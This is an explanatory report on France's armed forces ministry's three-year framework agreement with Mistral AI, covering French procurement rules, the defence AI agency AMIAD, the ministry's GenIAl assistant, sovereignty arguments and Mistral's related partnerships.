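# The French armed forces ministry's framework agreement with Mistral AI

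## What was agreed, and between whom

On 8 January 2026 France's Ministry of the Armed Forces announced that it had awarded a framework agreement to Mistral AI, a Paris company that develops artificial intelligence models. The agreement lets the armed forces, the ministry's directorates and services, and several public bodies attached to the ministry use Mistral's models, software and services, according to Marchandon's Reuters dispatch, *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*. The attached bodies include the Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), the aerospace research office ONERA and the navy's hydrographic service, SHOM. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*, which relays the ministry's press release, reports that the ministry notified the contract on 16 December 2025, meaning that it formally delivered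 the signed contract to Mistral, which put it into effect. The agreement lasts three years. AMIAD, the ministry's agency for defence AI, oversees it, and the ministry has not disclosed its value.

### Mistral AI

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive and a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded the company in 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had both worked at Meta. The company is unrelated to the Mistral anti-aircraft missile, which MBDA makes and French forces use.

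Mistral trains language models and sells products built on them: an assistant that carries out long tasks, coding tools, software that reads scanned documents, a service for training custom models, and computing capacity. It already had government customers when the French armed forces signed. Luxembourg's government chose the company in June 2025, and Mensch presented the choice as a commitment to "European strategic autonomy" (Luxembourg government, *Mistral AI and Luxembourg enter into a strategic partnership*, 2025).

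Mistral grew quickly during the first year of the military agreement. TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal* (2026) put its valuation at $14 billion when the agreement was announced. In September 2026 the company raised €3 billion from investors led by Samsung Electronics, at a valuation of more than €21 billion, which Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026) described as nearly double the previous one. That valuation is "post-money", meaning it includes the new cash; without it, the investors valued the business at a little over €18 billion. Mistral's own announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, said that the company operated in 20 countries and served more than 125 large enterprises, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC. It gave no revenue figure or headcount. TechRepublic had reported in January that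 Mistral had contracts with major corporations worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but that is a total of signed deals and a poor guide to annual income.

### Language models, weights and self-hosting

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and calculates which word, or fragment of a word, is likely to come next. To write an answer, it picks one of the likely fragments, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, hundreds or thousands of times for a long reply. The same process produces summaries, translations and computer code, and it also produces errors, because a fluent continuation can be false.

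The calculation is mostly multiplication and addition, and the program's weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random. In training, the developer's computers run the program on an enormous body of text, compare each prediction with the fragment that followed, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The finished model's ability to handle French grammar or a maintenance manual depends on these weights, which are stored in a file. At two bytes each, 8 billion weights take up 16 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single large graphics processor. Mistral's small Ministral 3 models can run on one such chip, according to TechRepublic, while the largest models need many chips.

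Anyone who has the file containing a model's weights and a suitable machine can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for others to download. Mistral has released models this way under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows users to modify them and use them commercially. A developer can publish the weights and still keep the training data and methods private. The developer of a proprietary model keeps the weights, and customers usually send their text over the internet to the developer's servers, which return the answer.

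Mistral offered both open and proprietary models in November 2025, so TechRepublic oversimplifies when it contrasts the company with OpenAI and Google, which it describes as locking their models away. That month, a few weeks before the military contract, two French government departments signed an agreement to trial Mistral Medium. Its text, the French Ministry of the Economy's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025), describes the purpose as testing the company's "modèles propriétaires" (proprietary models) in various digital products until June 2026.

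Self-hosting means running a model on machines that the user controls, so the text that users type and the documents they attach stay on those machines. Open-weight models allow this, but a developer can also license a proprietary model and install the weights on the customer's hardware. Army Recognition lists several ways of deploying Mistral's products: self-hosted, on the customer's own premises, or in a private cloud, meaning computers set aside for one customer that another company may own and maintain. In each case someone has to buy the processors, employ people who can keep them running, and install new versions. When the supplier hosts the model, it does that work.

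In a LinkedIn statement that Marchandon quotes, Mistral said its products for the ministry would run "on France's own infrastructure". It also said it would fine-tune models on defence data, meaning it would train existing models further on a smaller, specialised body of text.

The ministry could have downloaded Mistral's Apache-licensed models and run them on its own computers without signing anything. A contract is necessary for models whose weights the company does not release, the software around the models, and the time of Mistral's engineers.

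### How a French framework agreement works

French law defines a public contract as one that a public buyer concludes with a supplier to meet its needs for works, goods or services, in return for a price or an equivalent. *Fiche 12. Marchés publics*, a guide from the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, sets out this definition and distinguishes public contracts from subsidy agreements, in which the state supports a project that someone else has defined. The distinction matters for Mistral, which politicians often treat as a national champion, because under a public contract it earns money by supplying something the ministry has asked for.

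A framework agreement (*accord-cadre*) is a public contract that sets the terms on which a buyer may place orders over a fixed period, without ordering everything at the outset. It suits a buyer that knows what kind of thing it will need but not how much or when. In TechRepublic's reading, the framework lets the ministry adopt several tools over time and extend them from one branch to another, whereas a single contract would have tied it to one system.

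If a framework agreement sets all the terms, including prices, the buyer issues purchase orders (*bons de commande*) as needs arise. If it leaves some terms open, the parties settle them in follow-on contracts (*marchés subséquents*). French Business Law's *Article R2362-1 of the French Public procurement code* gives the rule for defence and security purchases in English.

One framework agreement can use both purchase orders and follow-on contracts. In 2026, a French buyer advertised in TED, the European Union's register of public tenders, for inertial units, which track movement without any outside signal. It planned to use purchase orders for further units and preventive maintenance, and follow-on contracts for repairs, special studies and upgrades that it could not yet define. A buyer of AI software is in much the same position, because the technology changes every few months and the buyer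 can price only some of its needs today.

A framework agreement runs from the date of notification. For example, a buyer in BOAMP (2026), the official bulletin of French public tenders, set a firm term of 24 months from that date, with two automatic one-year renewals, for a maximum of four years. Counted the same way, three years from 16 December 2025 would take the Mistral agreement to December 2028.

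A framework also has a ceiling, the most that the buyer may spend under it. French buyers could once leave this out, but on 17 June 2021 the Court of Justice of the European Union made a maximum amount compulsory in *Simonsen & Weel*, a Danish case about medical supplies (le Fustec, *Contrats Publics*, 2021). The DGA, the French ministry's arms procurement directorate, cites the ruling in its collection of model clauses for defence contracts, the *Recueil commenté de clauses contractuelles-types MDS* (2024), which no longer includes wording for order-based purchases with neither a minimum nor a maximum. Nothing public shows that the Mistral agreement uses the DGA's clauses.

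A framework agreement's ceiling is the most the buyer can spend, and actual spending can be much lower. In BOAMP (2025), a buyer advertised a single-supplier framework, run entirely through purchase orders, with maximums of €4.5 million for one lot and €95 million for the other. It estimated the total value at €38.4 million, well under half of the combined ceiling, and promised no minimum. Defence announcements often give only the upper figure. In December 2025, six days before the ministry notified the Mistral contract, Airbus (2025) announced a DGA framework for putting AI into Airbus-built military systems, worth "up to €50 million", so Airbus may receive much less than that.

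In an invented example, a ministry signs a three-year framework agreement with a software company, with a ceiling of €20 million and no minimum. The agreement sets prices: €300 a year for each user of a writing assistant, and €1,000 for a day of an engineer's time. A vehicle maintenance directorate wants the assistant for 600 staff for a year, and 50 days of an engineer's help to connect the assistant to its archive of manuals. It issues a purchase order for €230,000, of which €180,000 is for the licences and €50,000 for the engineering. The state must pay the €230,000 once the company delivers, and €19.77 million remains under the ceiling.

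A year later the directorate asks for a model trained further on its own fault reports. The price list doesn't cover this work, because nobody could say in advance how long it would take. If the framework provides for follow-on contracts, the two sides use one to agree the scope and price, and the sum counts against the same ceiling. If the directorate is unhappy with the assistant and no other part of the ministry orders anything, the company earns a total of €230,000 from its €20 million framework. Had the framework included a guaranteed minimum of €2 million, the ministry would have committed itself on the day of notification to ordering at least that much.

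Neither figure is public for the real agreement. The announcement therefore shows that the ministry and its attached bodies have a legal route to Mistral's products, but not how much they have ordered.

### Digital sovereignty

Mistral and the ministry's supporters in the press describe the agreement in terms of sovereignty. Digital sovereignty is a state's ability to use and change its digital systems without needing the consent of a foreign company or government. Any administration might want this, but a defence ministry has particular reasons to want it.

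One concern is secrecy. An officer who asks a model on a foreign company's servers to translate a captured document hands over the document and reveals that the army has it. Foreign law can make this worse. Army Recognition singles out American cloud and data laws that apply outside the United States. The best known, the CLOUD Act of 2018, lets American authorities demand data from companies under their jurisdiction even when the servers are in Europe.

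Another reason is continuity of supply. A supplier can close an account or withdraw a product, and its government can ban the export. This would be a nuisance for an office that uses a model to draft letters, but a headquarters that has rebuilt its planning around the model could lose it in the middle of a crisis, quite possibly one in which its own government and the supplier's disagree.

Self-hosting deals with much of this whatever the developer's nationality. An American or Chinese open-weight model running on a closed French network sends no data back to its developer, and nobody can recall the file. The case for a French supplier therefore has to rest on continued cooperation and trust in the weights. A ministry that wants the next version, or wants its engineers to work with the developer's on classified data, still depends on the company's cooperation, and French authorities have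 more influence over a company in Paris than over one in California. Trust matters because nobody can tell how a model will behave in every situation by inspecting its weights. Army Recognition lists control over "model behavior" among the benefits of choosing Mistral, though this is the outlet's own argument and not a statement by the ministry.

Mistral uses the word differently. Its September 2026 announcement defined sovereign AI, for any customer including private firms, as control over data, models, computing capacity and the systems in daily use. That definition does not concern borders, so a German carmaker or a British bank could meet it by running Mistral's models on its own machines. It would not depend on Mistral's servers, but it would still be using a foreign supplier's technology. The French ministry's aim is national. In its account of the December 2025 contract, Airbus describes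 AMIAD as an agency created to enable France to master AI and "avoid dependence on other nations".

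## 2024: an agency for defence AI and the ministry's own assistant

The ministry created AMIAD on 1 May 2024 because it had many AI projects and few finished tools. The agency was nineteen months old when the ministry notified the Mistral contract. A press kit from early 2025, the Ministère des Armées' *L'IA enjeux de défense*, counts more than 400 use cases, meaning tasks for which part of the ministry had proposed or tried AI. Some were only ideas, while the forces already used others. The finance committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, gave the same number in its report on the 2025 budget but described all of the cases as under test, which overstates the progress of the ideas and understates that of the working systems. Neither document breaks the total down by stage.

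### Why the ministry wanted an agency

The ministry had published its first AI roadmap in 2018, and a small team in its innovation agency, the AID, tracked the resulting projects. In an October 2024 budget opinion for the Assemblée nationale, the MP Anne Le Hénanff found that several services had nonetheless launched similar projects, some of which overlapped with Artemis.IA, the ministry's own platform for running AI services. She attributed the decision to create an agency to the arrival of ChatGPT, which made the scattered effort look slow.

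The new strategy took the form of a ministerial instruction dated 18 January 2024. Sébastien Lecornu, then armed forces minister, unveiled it on 8 March (Vie publique, *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*). In an address that day at the École polytechnique, an engineering school with military status, he announced AMIAD and compared it with the atomic energy commission that France founded in 1945 (Lecornu, 2024, *Ordre du jour*). The comparison explains the ambition for the state to hold the expertise itself, but it fits the technology less well. Bertrand Rondepierre, AMIAD's director, later pointed out to MPs that anyone can run powerful algorithms on an ordinary computer, whereas a nuclear programme first requires mastery of a complex technology.

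According to the press kit, the strategy aims to coordinate existing projects, plan for future uses, and speed up the move from trial to general use. By October 2024 the ministry also had 15 data and AI centres spread across its services (Ministère des Armées, 2024), close to the people who use the tools.

In its conference slides *Défense et IA* (2024), AMIAD summarised its mission as "Mettre l'IA en production", or putting AI into production. A trial needs a willing unit, a sample of data and a computer. To put the software into regular use, someone has to obtain security approval to run it on a military network, find machines to host it, connect it to live data and keep it up to date for years. A logistics unit or an air base can rarely do all that alone, and AMIAD handles infrastructure and security approval at the level of the whole ministry.

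### What AMIAD may decide, build and buy

Decree 2024-376 of 23 April 2024 made AMIAD a *service à compétence nationale*, a unit with a nationwide remit that is part of the ministry and has no separate legal personality. AMIAD reports directly to the minister. Le Hénanff lists six missions: carrying out the ministry's AI policy, running ministry-level projects, acting as technical authority, promoting defence AI, leading academic research, and forming partnerships with public bodies and companies.

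The Bulletin officiel des armées' *Instruction relative à l'organisation et au fonctionnement de l'agence ministérielle* (2024), which Rondepierre signed on 4 September, makes the director accountable for the agency's work to an executive committee. The minister chairs this committee, which sets the ministry's AI strategy. Its permanent members are the chief of the defence staff, the head of the DGA, the secretary-general for administration and the director-general for digital affairs. These four also run the services that AMIAD supplies or works alongside.

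As technical authority for defence AI, the director issues opinions on technical questions. The instruction gives the agency no general veto over other services' AI projects, so the press kit's claim that AMIAD "supervises" every AI project in the ministry may overstate its authority. Le Hénanff expected the agency to bring projects together without dictating to the services, but she also wanted it to have strong powers so that it would not become another powerless body. Rondepierre said the agency had deliberately avoided taking work away from others.

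AMIAD's engineers may build AI services themselves or commission them from others. The director can sign defence contracts, chairs the committees that examine them and manages the agency's budget unit. A purchasing cell draws up the contract strategy, runs the agency's own purchasing procedures and monitors those the DGA runs on its behalf.

The DGA keeps most of the large arms programmes, including their AI. When an MP asked about money for an uncrewed combat aircraft, Rondepierre said the programme remained with the DGA and he did not control it. The DGA also provides AMIAD with recruitment, payment and site services. The armed services are AMIAD's customers and keep their own data centres and projects. AMIAD meets them and the other directorates every quarter to compare plans and maintain a map of what each is doing. DIRISI, the joint directorate for networks and information systems, works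 with AMIAD on infrastructure. The AID still leads on innovation, with AMIAD's help where a project involves AI.

Le Hénanff counted at least five bodies that AMIAD would have to coordinate with and called the governance uncertain. Companies she had interviewed were worried about it too. In January 2025 the minister announced a digital commissariat that would bring several of these bodies together. Rondepierre told MPs that AMIAD would eventually join it, but that he would not consider a merger before the end of 2026. He also said he expected to keep reporting to the minister.

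### Sites, staff and fields of work

AMIAD's main site is at Bruz, near Rennes, on the grounds of the DGA's centre for information technology and electronic warfare. The management and most of the engineers work there. In June 2026 the ministry opened a new building for them, on the day it announced that defence AI was an essential security interest, according to AASSDN's *L'IA de défense désignée comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité*. The research unit is on the École polytechnique campus at Palaiseau, south of Paris. Rondepierre signed the March 2025 memorandum with Mistral at the unit's opening, as the Ministère des Armées reported. AMIAD also has a small office in the ministry's headquarters at Balard in Paris. The research side has since added a joint robotics laboratory with the engineering school ENSTA. Theatrum Belli's *Création d'un laboratoire dédié à l'IA et de la robotique* (2026)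 describes the February 2026 agreement that created it.

The agency started with about fifty experts from existing ministry teams, who joined in September 2024. It had 105 people on 1 January 2025. It planned for 200 posts that year and 300 in 2026, 250 of them technical and 50 in research. Rondepierre wanted about thirty of the 300 to be serving military personnel. They would come from operational jobs, stay for two or three years and take what they had learned back to the forces. DINUM, the state's interministerial digital directorate, had published pay scales that gave the agency some flexibility on salaries. The agency could not match private firms' pay, but he said pay no longer prevented it from hiring.

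The ministry divides AI into three fields, and AMIAD works in all of them.

- Embedded AI runs inside weapons and vehicles and has to respond in real time with whatever computing power is on board. With the army's technical section, AMIAD has worked on Proteus, a 20 mm anti-aircraft gun with a camera and a computer. The software predicts where a small drone will be and proposes the point at which to aim.
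- Operational AI helps headquarters and analysts understand a situation and plan. Examples include reading satellite images and sorting underwater sounds so that the navy's acoustic analysts hear only the useful ones.
- Administrative AI, which the ministry calls *organique*, serves personnel management, finance, health and buildings.

Language models are useful mostly in the third field and for paperwork in the second, not in equipment such as gun sights. So although the whole ministry can use the Mistral agreement, much of the military AI that AMIAD is known for depends on other kinds of software.

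### The budget

Rondepierre told MPs in January 2025 that the ministry had chosen not to transfer to AMIAD all of the €1.8 billion the minister had announced for AI. Reports that the agency receives around €300 million a year go back to an interview Lecornu gave *Les Echos* on 8 March 2024. Research Professional News' *Amiad will house 300 technical and research staff* relayed the figure and noted that it would account for the whole €2 billion promised for defence AI between 2024 and 2030 (seven years at €300 million comes to €2.1 billion). The DGA and the armed services would then have had to pay for their AI from other funds.

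Budget documents give €300 million as the 2025 figure for all of the ministry's defence AI. The Ministère des Armées' *Le budget des armées conforme à la loi de programmation militaire 2024-2030* (2024) allots that sum in payment credits, the money the ministry may pay out during the year, and describes it as an increase of €100 million. If the comparison is with the previous year, the total for 2024 was about €200 million, well above the €130 million that some reports give. The ministry put the 2026 figure at more than €400 million, according to the Assemblée nationale finance committee's report on that year's budget.

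AMIAD's own running budget was about €2 million in 2025, according to Le Hénanff. That is €10,000 for each of the 200 posts planned that year, too little to cover salaries, computers or large software contracts. Other parts of the defence budget pay for those. The funding for Asgard, the ministry's classified AI supercomputer, comes from a programme for preparing and using the forces. The agency also has its own line in the programme for general support, to which *Amendement n° II-2424* (Rimbert, Laporte and colleagues, 2025) proposed adding €10 million. No published figure covers everything that AMIAD spends or controls, but the total for 2025 was between €2 million and €300 million.

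### Rondepierre on building and buying

Rondepierre worked for Google DeepMind before joining the ministry in February 2024. On 29 January 2025 he told the defence committee how the agency chooses between its own engineers and outside suppliers, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées* (2025).

For decades, he said, the ministry had tended to outsource, but software now required it to bring skills back in-house. AMIAD makes some things itself (*faire*), has others make some for it (*faire faire*), and makes some jointly (*faire avec*). He said the joint work was needed because the ministry's data is secret and cannot circulate freely. Theatrum Belli's *Collaboration entre Dassault Aviation et l'Agence ministérielle pour l'IA de défense* presents the agency's agreement with the aircraft maker Dassault Aviation as a demonstration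 of *faire avec*.

He saw no reason to use his own teams if a company could offer the right quality at the right price and on time, and he did not regard the agency as a competitor of private firms. Some work stays with the state whatever the market offers, and he gave nuclear deterrence as the ultimate example.

He was already speaking of a partnership with Mistral five weeks before the two sides signed the memorandum. He valued the company's French roots and international reputation. In his view, the ministry would benefit from Mistral's know-how, and Mistral could tell other customers that it supplied the armed forces and had worked on unusual problems, such as hyperspectral images, which record many more bands of light than an ordinary photograph. But he did not want to turn Mistral into a defence company, because that would distract it from its main business. The arrangement is sensible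 for a ministry that wants civilian customers to bear most of the cost of new models, but it also limits the ministry's influence, since a company that earns most of its money elsewhere will design its products mainly for other customers.

MPs pressed him on dependence and on the gap between French spending and that of the United States and China. He replied that the agency had enough money and people for its mission, but that more machines would let it work faster. He wanted France to be able to act alone if developers stopped releasing open models. That would be hard. He said that retraining a large language model for defence in a roughly reasonable time would take the whole of the computer the ministry then had. The graphics processors would still come from Nvidia, which he described as having a near-monopoly.

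In-house AI expertise is useful even when the ministry buys tools from outside suppliers. Rondepierre told the Assemblée nationale that AMIAD audits outside tools for security and alignment (whether a model behaves as its users intend). An organisation with no AI engineers would have to rely on the supplier's claims about both.

### GenIAl, the ministry's own assistant

Two weeks after the hearing, in a press release of 12 February, the Ministère des Armées (2025) presented a generative AI platform called GenIAl, which it had begun opening to all its civilian and military staff at the start of the year after several months of trials. The first version had five functions:

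- a chatbot that answers questions and helps to draft text;
- a tool that summarises documents;
- a translator for messages and documents;
- transcription of audio recordings;
- text recognition, which turns the words in an image or a scan into an editable file.

One language model can do the first three jobs, but transcription and text recognition usually need separate models trained on sound and images. GenIAl is therefore probably a shared interface to several programs.

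GenIAl runs on Intradef, the ministry's internal network, using processors that the ministry bought and installed there. Intradef carries documents only up to *diffusion restreinte*, a protective marking below "secret", so an officer cannot use GenIAl to summarise a classified plan.

The data and AI centre of the ministry's general secretariat for administration built the platform with the defence staff and the DGA. The release lists AMIAD as one of four bodies that helped bring it into service. Rondepierre had told MPs that "we" delivered a ministerial chatbot in 2024. He probably meant GenIAl, a joint project in which his agency played a supporting part. AMIAD had existed for only a few months when the trials took place.

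The ministry did not name the model behind the chatbot or its developer. It described it only as a first conversational model adapted to the ministry and better able to handle its vocabulary. That wording suggests that the team adapted an existing model, perhaps by fine-tuning, and Rondepierre's remarks about computing power make training from scratch unlikely. The ministry called the platform "sovereign" in its release. That description fits the hosting, but outsiders cannot tell whether it also fits the model's weights without knowing which model it is.

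The release also gave no user numbers. "All staff" can mean at most about 270,000 people, the number the ministry employed in 2023, of whom 207,000 were military. The deployment was gradual, and people with access to an assistant do not necessarily use it. Olivier Aguillon, who runs an AI laboratory at the defence staff, hoped that officers would spend the time they saved on the stages of staff work that need more thought. The ministry published no measurement of the time saved.

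By early 2025, the ministry had its own assistant for everyday writing and could put one on an internal network without the kind of contract it signed with Mistral that December. It had not shown that its own teams could keep up with companies that release new models every few months.

### What overseeing the Mistral agreement can mean

The ministry has made AMIAD responsible for overseeing the agreement but has not published the contract. The agency's general powers are publicly documented, but how it applies them to Mistral largely has to be inferred.

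**Choosing uses.** One of AMIAD's deputy directors prepares the agency's product strategy with the armed services, the DGA and the administration, and a cell tracks their needs. It would be natural for requests for Mistral's tools to go through the same people, who could spot duplicate requests from different directorates, but no published rule obliges a directorate to ask AMIAD first. The position of the attached bodies is even less clear. The CEA, ONERA and SHOM have their own legal personality and budgets, so they may well place their own orders.

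Rondepierre, the agency's director, has documented authority to sign defence contracts, but it is not public whether he signed this one or the DGA did so on the agency's behalf. It is also not public who signs the purchase orders. AMIAD could approve each order, or it could negotiate the terms and let the directorates buy for themselves within the ceiling. Approving each order would give it real control over spending, but orders would have to queue for approval. If the directorates bought for themselves, AMIAD would learn of many purchases only afterwards. In June 2026, the ministry gave the agency a further procurement task as part of new rules for buying defence AI.

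The instruction in the Bulletin officiel des armées makes a quality cell responsible for AMIAD's method for evaluating outside products, and the technical branch can certify defence AI products where necessary. Together with the audits that Rondepierre described, this makes it very likely that AMIAD examines Mistral's models before the forces use them. The agency has not published any results, a pass mark or a list of the tests. A new version of a model can behave differently from the last, so a single test at the start of a three-year agreement would not be enough. How often the agency repeats its tests is also unknown.

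AMIAD employs security specialists and data engineers, and shares with DIRISI the task of adapting the ministry's security procedures to AI. Rondepierre told MPs that the rules on defence secrets still followed the logic of paper documents in a safe, with intelligence, equipment and logistics data kept separate. A model that draws on several of these categories can reveal information that the reader has no right to see. A fine-tuned model can do the same by reproducing passages from its training data. AMIAD is the obvious candidate to decide which documents Mistral's engineers may see and who may use the resulting model, though the services that own the documents have good reason to insist on a say.

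The minister oversees the agency mainly through the executive committee. The ministry's inspectorate, the Contrôle général des armées, is notified of the committee's meetings and may send a representative. The Cour des comptes, the national audit court, can examine AMIAD's accounts, as it can for any state service. The ministry's ethics committee, which has only an advisory role, visited the agency in 2024. One weakness is that AMIAD's own quality cell checks the conformity of the AI products the agency builds. With a Mistral model, the agency is at least judging somebody else's work, but it also has an interest in the success of a partnership it arranged.

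Parliament votes the agency's funding and can question its director, as it did in January 2025. Rondepierre promised MPs that if they asked about a particular system, he could show them evidence of how the agency had applied the ethical rules. He also declined several times to go into detail because the hearing was public. Le Hénanff had kept the descriptive parts of her opinion short for reasons of defence secrecy.

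## March 2025 to January 2026: from memorandum to framework agreement

AMIAD and Mistral signed a memorandum on 4 March 2025 at the opening of the agency's research unit in Palaiseau, nine months before the ministry notified the framework agreement. Bertrand Rondepierre signed for AMIAD, and Guillaume Lample, Mistral's co-founder and scientific director, signed for the company. Sébastien Lecornu, the armed forces minister, was present. The programme in the Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration du pôle recherche de l'AMIAD par Sébastien Lecornu, ministre des Armées* (2025) allotted five minutes to the signing, between the minister's speech and the unveiling of a plaque. That evening Lecornu also announced €15 million for a defence institute on the École polytechnique campus and launched an AMIAD project to develop autonomous robots that operate in packs.

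### What the memorandum committed the parties to

The document was a *protocole d'accord*, a title that has no fixed effect in French law. People use it for both binding settlements and loose statements of intent. A judge would look at what the parties had promised in the text, which AMIAD and Mistral have not published.

The ministry's language on the day suggests the looser kind of agreement. In its press release, *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche de l'Agence ministérielle* (2025), the ministry wrote that the two sides had "amorcé un rapprochement stratégique" (begun to draw closer strategically) and referred to the partnership as a future one. It mentioned no price, quantity or deadline.

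AMIAD could use a memorandum to settle what the two teams would study and how they would handle each other's confidential information, but it needed a public contract to buy Mistral's products for the whole ministry. The memorandum is therefore very unlikely to have been a disguised large order.

The ministry described two strands of work: joint research and the "industrialisation" of certain products for French defence. It had created AMIAD to speed up this same step from trial to general use.

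The framework agreement appears to continue the second strand. Marchandon reports that it builds on the cooperation announced in March. Neither side has described the talks in between or said which products, if any, they had industrialised by December.

### The joint research

Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) lists four research themes: multimodal models, robotics, automation and embedded systems. They match the ministry's list from a year earlier almost word for word.

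A multimodal model works with more than one kind of input, usually text and images and sometimes sound. An analyst could give it an aerial photograph and ask in plain French how many lorries are parked beside the hangar. With a text-only language model, someone would have to describe the photograph first.

Robotics researchers want to use the general knowledge in such models to control machines. Conventional robots run routines that engineers wrote for situations they foresaw, whereas a model trained on text and images may be able to follow an instruction nobody programmed, such as "go round the fallen tree". AMIAD's robot packs would be an obvious place to try this, but neither the ministry nor Mistral has publicly linked the company to that project. In July 2026 Mistral released Robostral Navigate, its first model for guiding machines through physical space, which also has no public link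 to AMIAD.

"Automation" is the vaguest of the four, since it could cover factory machinery or office software. Given Mistral's business, it most likely refers to agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task in several steps, such as searching a database, opening the files it finds and filling in a form.

The ministry lists "modèles embarqués" (embedded models) where Mistral lists "embedded systems". Both refer to AI that runs on board a vehicle, aircraft or sensor. The model has to be small because the equipment has limited power and memory, and it has to work offline because an enemy may be jamming the radio. Mistral released three small models in December 2025, the largest with 14 billion weights. A model of that size would still be demanding for a small drone, though a vehicle or ship could carry the hardware to run it.

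Three of the four themes have clear uses in battlefield machines, whereas most of the tools in descriptions of the framework agreement are for desk work. Mistral published the list of themes in April 2026, four months after notification, and described the research in the present tense without mentioning the framework agreement. The research therefore seems to have continued alongside the purchasing. It isn't clear whether the two sides still conduct it under the memorandum or have since signed a research contract.

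### Helsing and Luxembourg

Mistral already had a defence partner when Lample went to Palaiseau. It had announced a partnership with Helsing, a German defence technology firm, on 10 February 2025, during the international AI summit in Paris. Helsing was founded in 2021, writes software for weapons and vehicles, and was worth €5 billion in 2024, according to The Next Web (2025). It also makes strike drones that Ukraine has used in combat and has worked on electronic warfare for the Eurofighter jet.

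The partners planned to develop vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction in ordinary words and produce commands for a machine, such as "turn left" or "climb". Developers usually start with a model that already handles text and images, then train it further on recordings that pair a machine's camera footage with how its operator moved it. If the training works, an operator can tell a drone to follow a road and report any vehicles instead of steering it.

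In Helsing's (2025) announcement, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called his company's models "instrumental in developing a new generation of defence systems". Antoine Bordes, Helsing's vice-president for AI, spoke of systems that work with humans. Neither company named a weapon that would carry the models or said how much control operators would keep over the decision to fire. In April 2026, Mistral AI's *Helsing develops next-generation AI systems for European defense* (2026) still described the partnership in much the same terms as the announcement.

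Rondepierre had told MPs twelve days before the Helsing announcement that he did not want to turn Mistral into a defence company. The partnership did not make it one, since most of Mistral's named customers are civilian, but it showed that the company would work on military systems and had not waited for a French order to begin. The partnership is also the closest Mistral's defence business comes to weapons. It is between two private companies and the French ministry is not a party to it, so the Helsing models are poor evidence of what French forces can order.

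Luxembourg signed a military contract with Mistral before France did. As part of its June 2025 partnership with the company, the defence minister signed a separate contract to bring AI tools into the work of the Luxembourg Armed Forces, which are among the smallest in NATO. The Luxembourg government said that all the partnership's products would be hosted on site and that sensitive data would stay under the state's exclusive control. It did not publish a value either. The French order matters more because it covers larger forces and more institutions, but Mistral had already had six months to learn what a defence ministry asks of a supplier.

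### Dates and duration

The published terms of the French agreement would fill less than a page. They come from the ministry's press release of 8 January 2026, which Reuters and Army Recognition reported on, and from Mistral's statement on LinkedIn.

The agreement's three years run from its notification in December 2025, 23 days before the January date that appears in most headlines. Nobody has said whether the three years are a firm term or include optional renewals. If the ministry used a firm first year with two renewals, for example, it could leave the agreement in December 2026 by not renewing.

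Some outlets reported the award late. Tech Newsday's *France taps Mistral AI for sovereign defence AI rollout*, published on 31 March 2026, presented it as news, although it correctly gave December 2025 as the date of notification. A reader who saw only the publication date could have thought the article described a second contract.

### What Mistral supplies

The models, software and services in Marchandon's dispatch are different kinds of purchase. The software around a model includes the page where an officer types a question, the program that finds relevant documents, and the controls on who may see them. Buying services mainly means paying for people's time.

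DefenseMirror's *Mistral AI Wins French Defence Deal to Deploy Advanced AI Systems* (2026) gives more detail on the last point, reporting that the forces and public bodies will have access to Mistral's "teams of scientists and engineers", who will build applications for particular operational needs. The article closely follows the company's statement, so this is best read as Mistral's description of the offer. For a ministry with few AI engineers of its own, that access may be worth as much as the models, some of which anyone can download.

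Army Recognition gives a longer list: general-purpose models, assistants, document-processing tools and custom agents. The list resembles Mistral's public catalogue, and the outlet refers to the company's product portfolio when explaining the deal's value. The ministry may have bought access to all of the catalogue or only part of it.

Mistral promised to deploy its products on "France's own infrastructure", "ensuring full control over critical data and technologies". This is looser than Luxembourg's promise of on-site hosting, because it could mean the ministry's machines, those of another public body or a French company's data centre. Classified work must run on machines that the state has approved for secrets, but much of the ministry's paperwork is unclassified.

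Official comments on the agreement's purpose were brief and general. Rondepierre said that by integrating Mistral's most advanced solutions "we consolidate our position and prepare the armed forces for future challenges". He did not name a task the models would take over or a test on which they had outperformed a competitor's models.

Press reports filled in the agreement's aims and likely uses. Tech Newsday attributed to the ministry the goal of speeding up data exploitation, staff work and operational decisions, but Army Recognition presents the same three aims, in almost the same words, as its own description. Army Recognition also lists likely army uses, from translating manuals to searching maintenance records, which it presents as an inference from Mistral's products. Its headline, "France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military", overstates the article, which reports a right to order rather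 than any installed software.

### Who may use the agreement

The agreement is open to the armed forces, the ministry's own directorates and services, and public bodies attached to the ministry. The ministry named three of these bodies, CEA, ONERA and SHOM, which Marchandon describes as examples, not a complete list. Engineering schools overseen by the ministry, including the École polytechnique, may also be eligible.

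AMIAD steers the agreement for all these bodies. Marchandon writes only that the agreement enables them to "utilize" Mistral's products, so it is unclear whether they may place their own orders or only receive licences that the ministry has bought.

ONERA, France's aerospace research office, runs large wind tunnels and studies aircraft, missiles, radar and space for military and civil customers. Its researchers could use a language model to search decades of test reports, write and check code, or convert old simulation programs into a newer language. A language model can't replace the simulations themselves, which solve physical equations at millions of points to calculate, for example, how air flows over a wing. Specialised AI models, once trained, can approximate the results much faster. In May 2026 Mistral bought Emmi AI, an Austrian company that makes such models for industrial engineering.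 ONERA would have an obvious interest in them if the agreement covers products that Mistral acquired after signing.

**SHOM** maps the seabed around France's coasts and overseas territories, publishes nautical charts and tide predictions, and supplies the navy with information about the sea. It has been a public body separate from the navy since 2007. Army Recognition suggests that SHOM could use Mistral's products to process hydrographic and geospatial data. They would suit only part of that work, because depth soundings are long tables of positions and numbers that require specialised software. A text-recognition model would be more useful for old survey logs, many of them handwritten, and a language model could draft and translate SHOM's warnings to ships about wrecks, cables and faulty lights.

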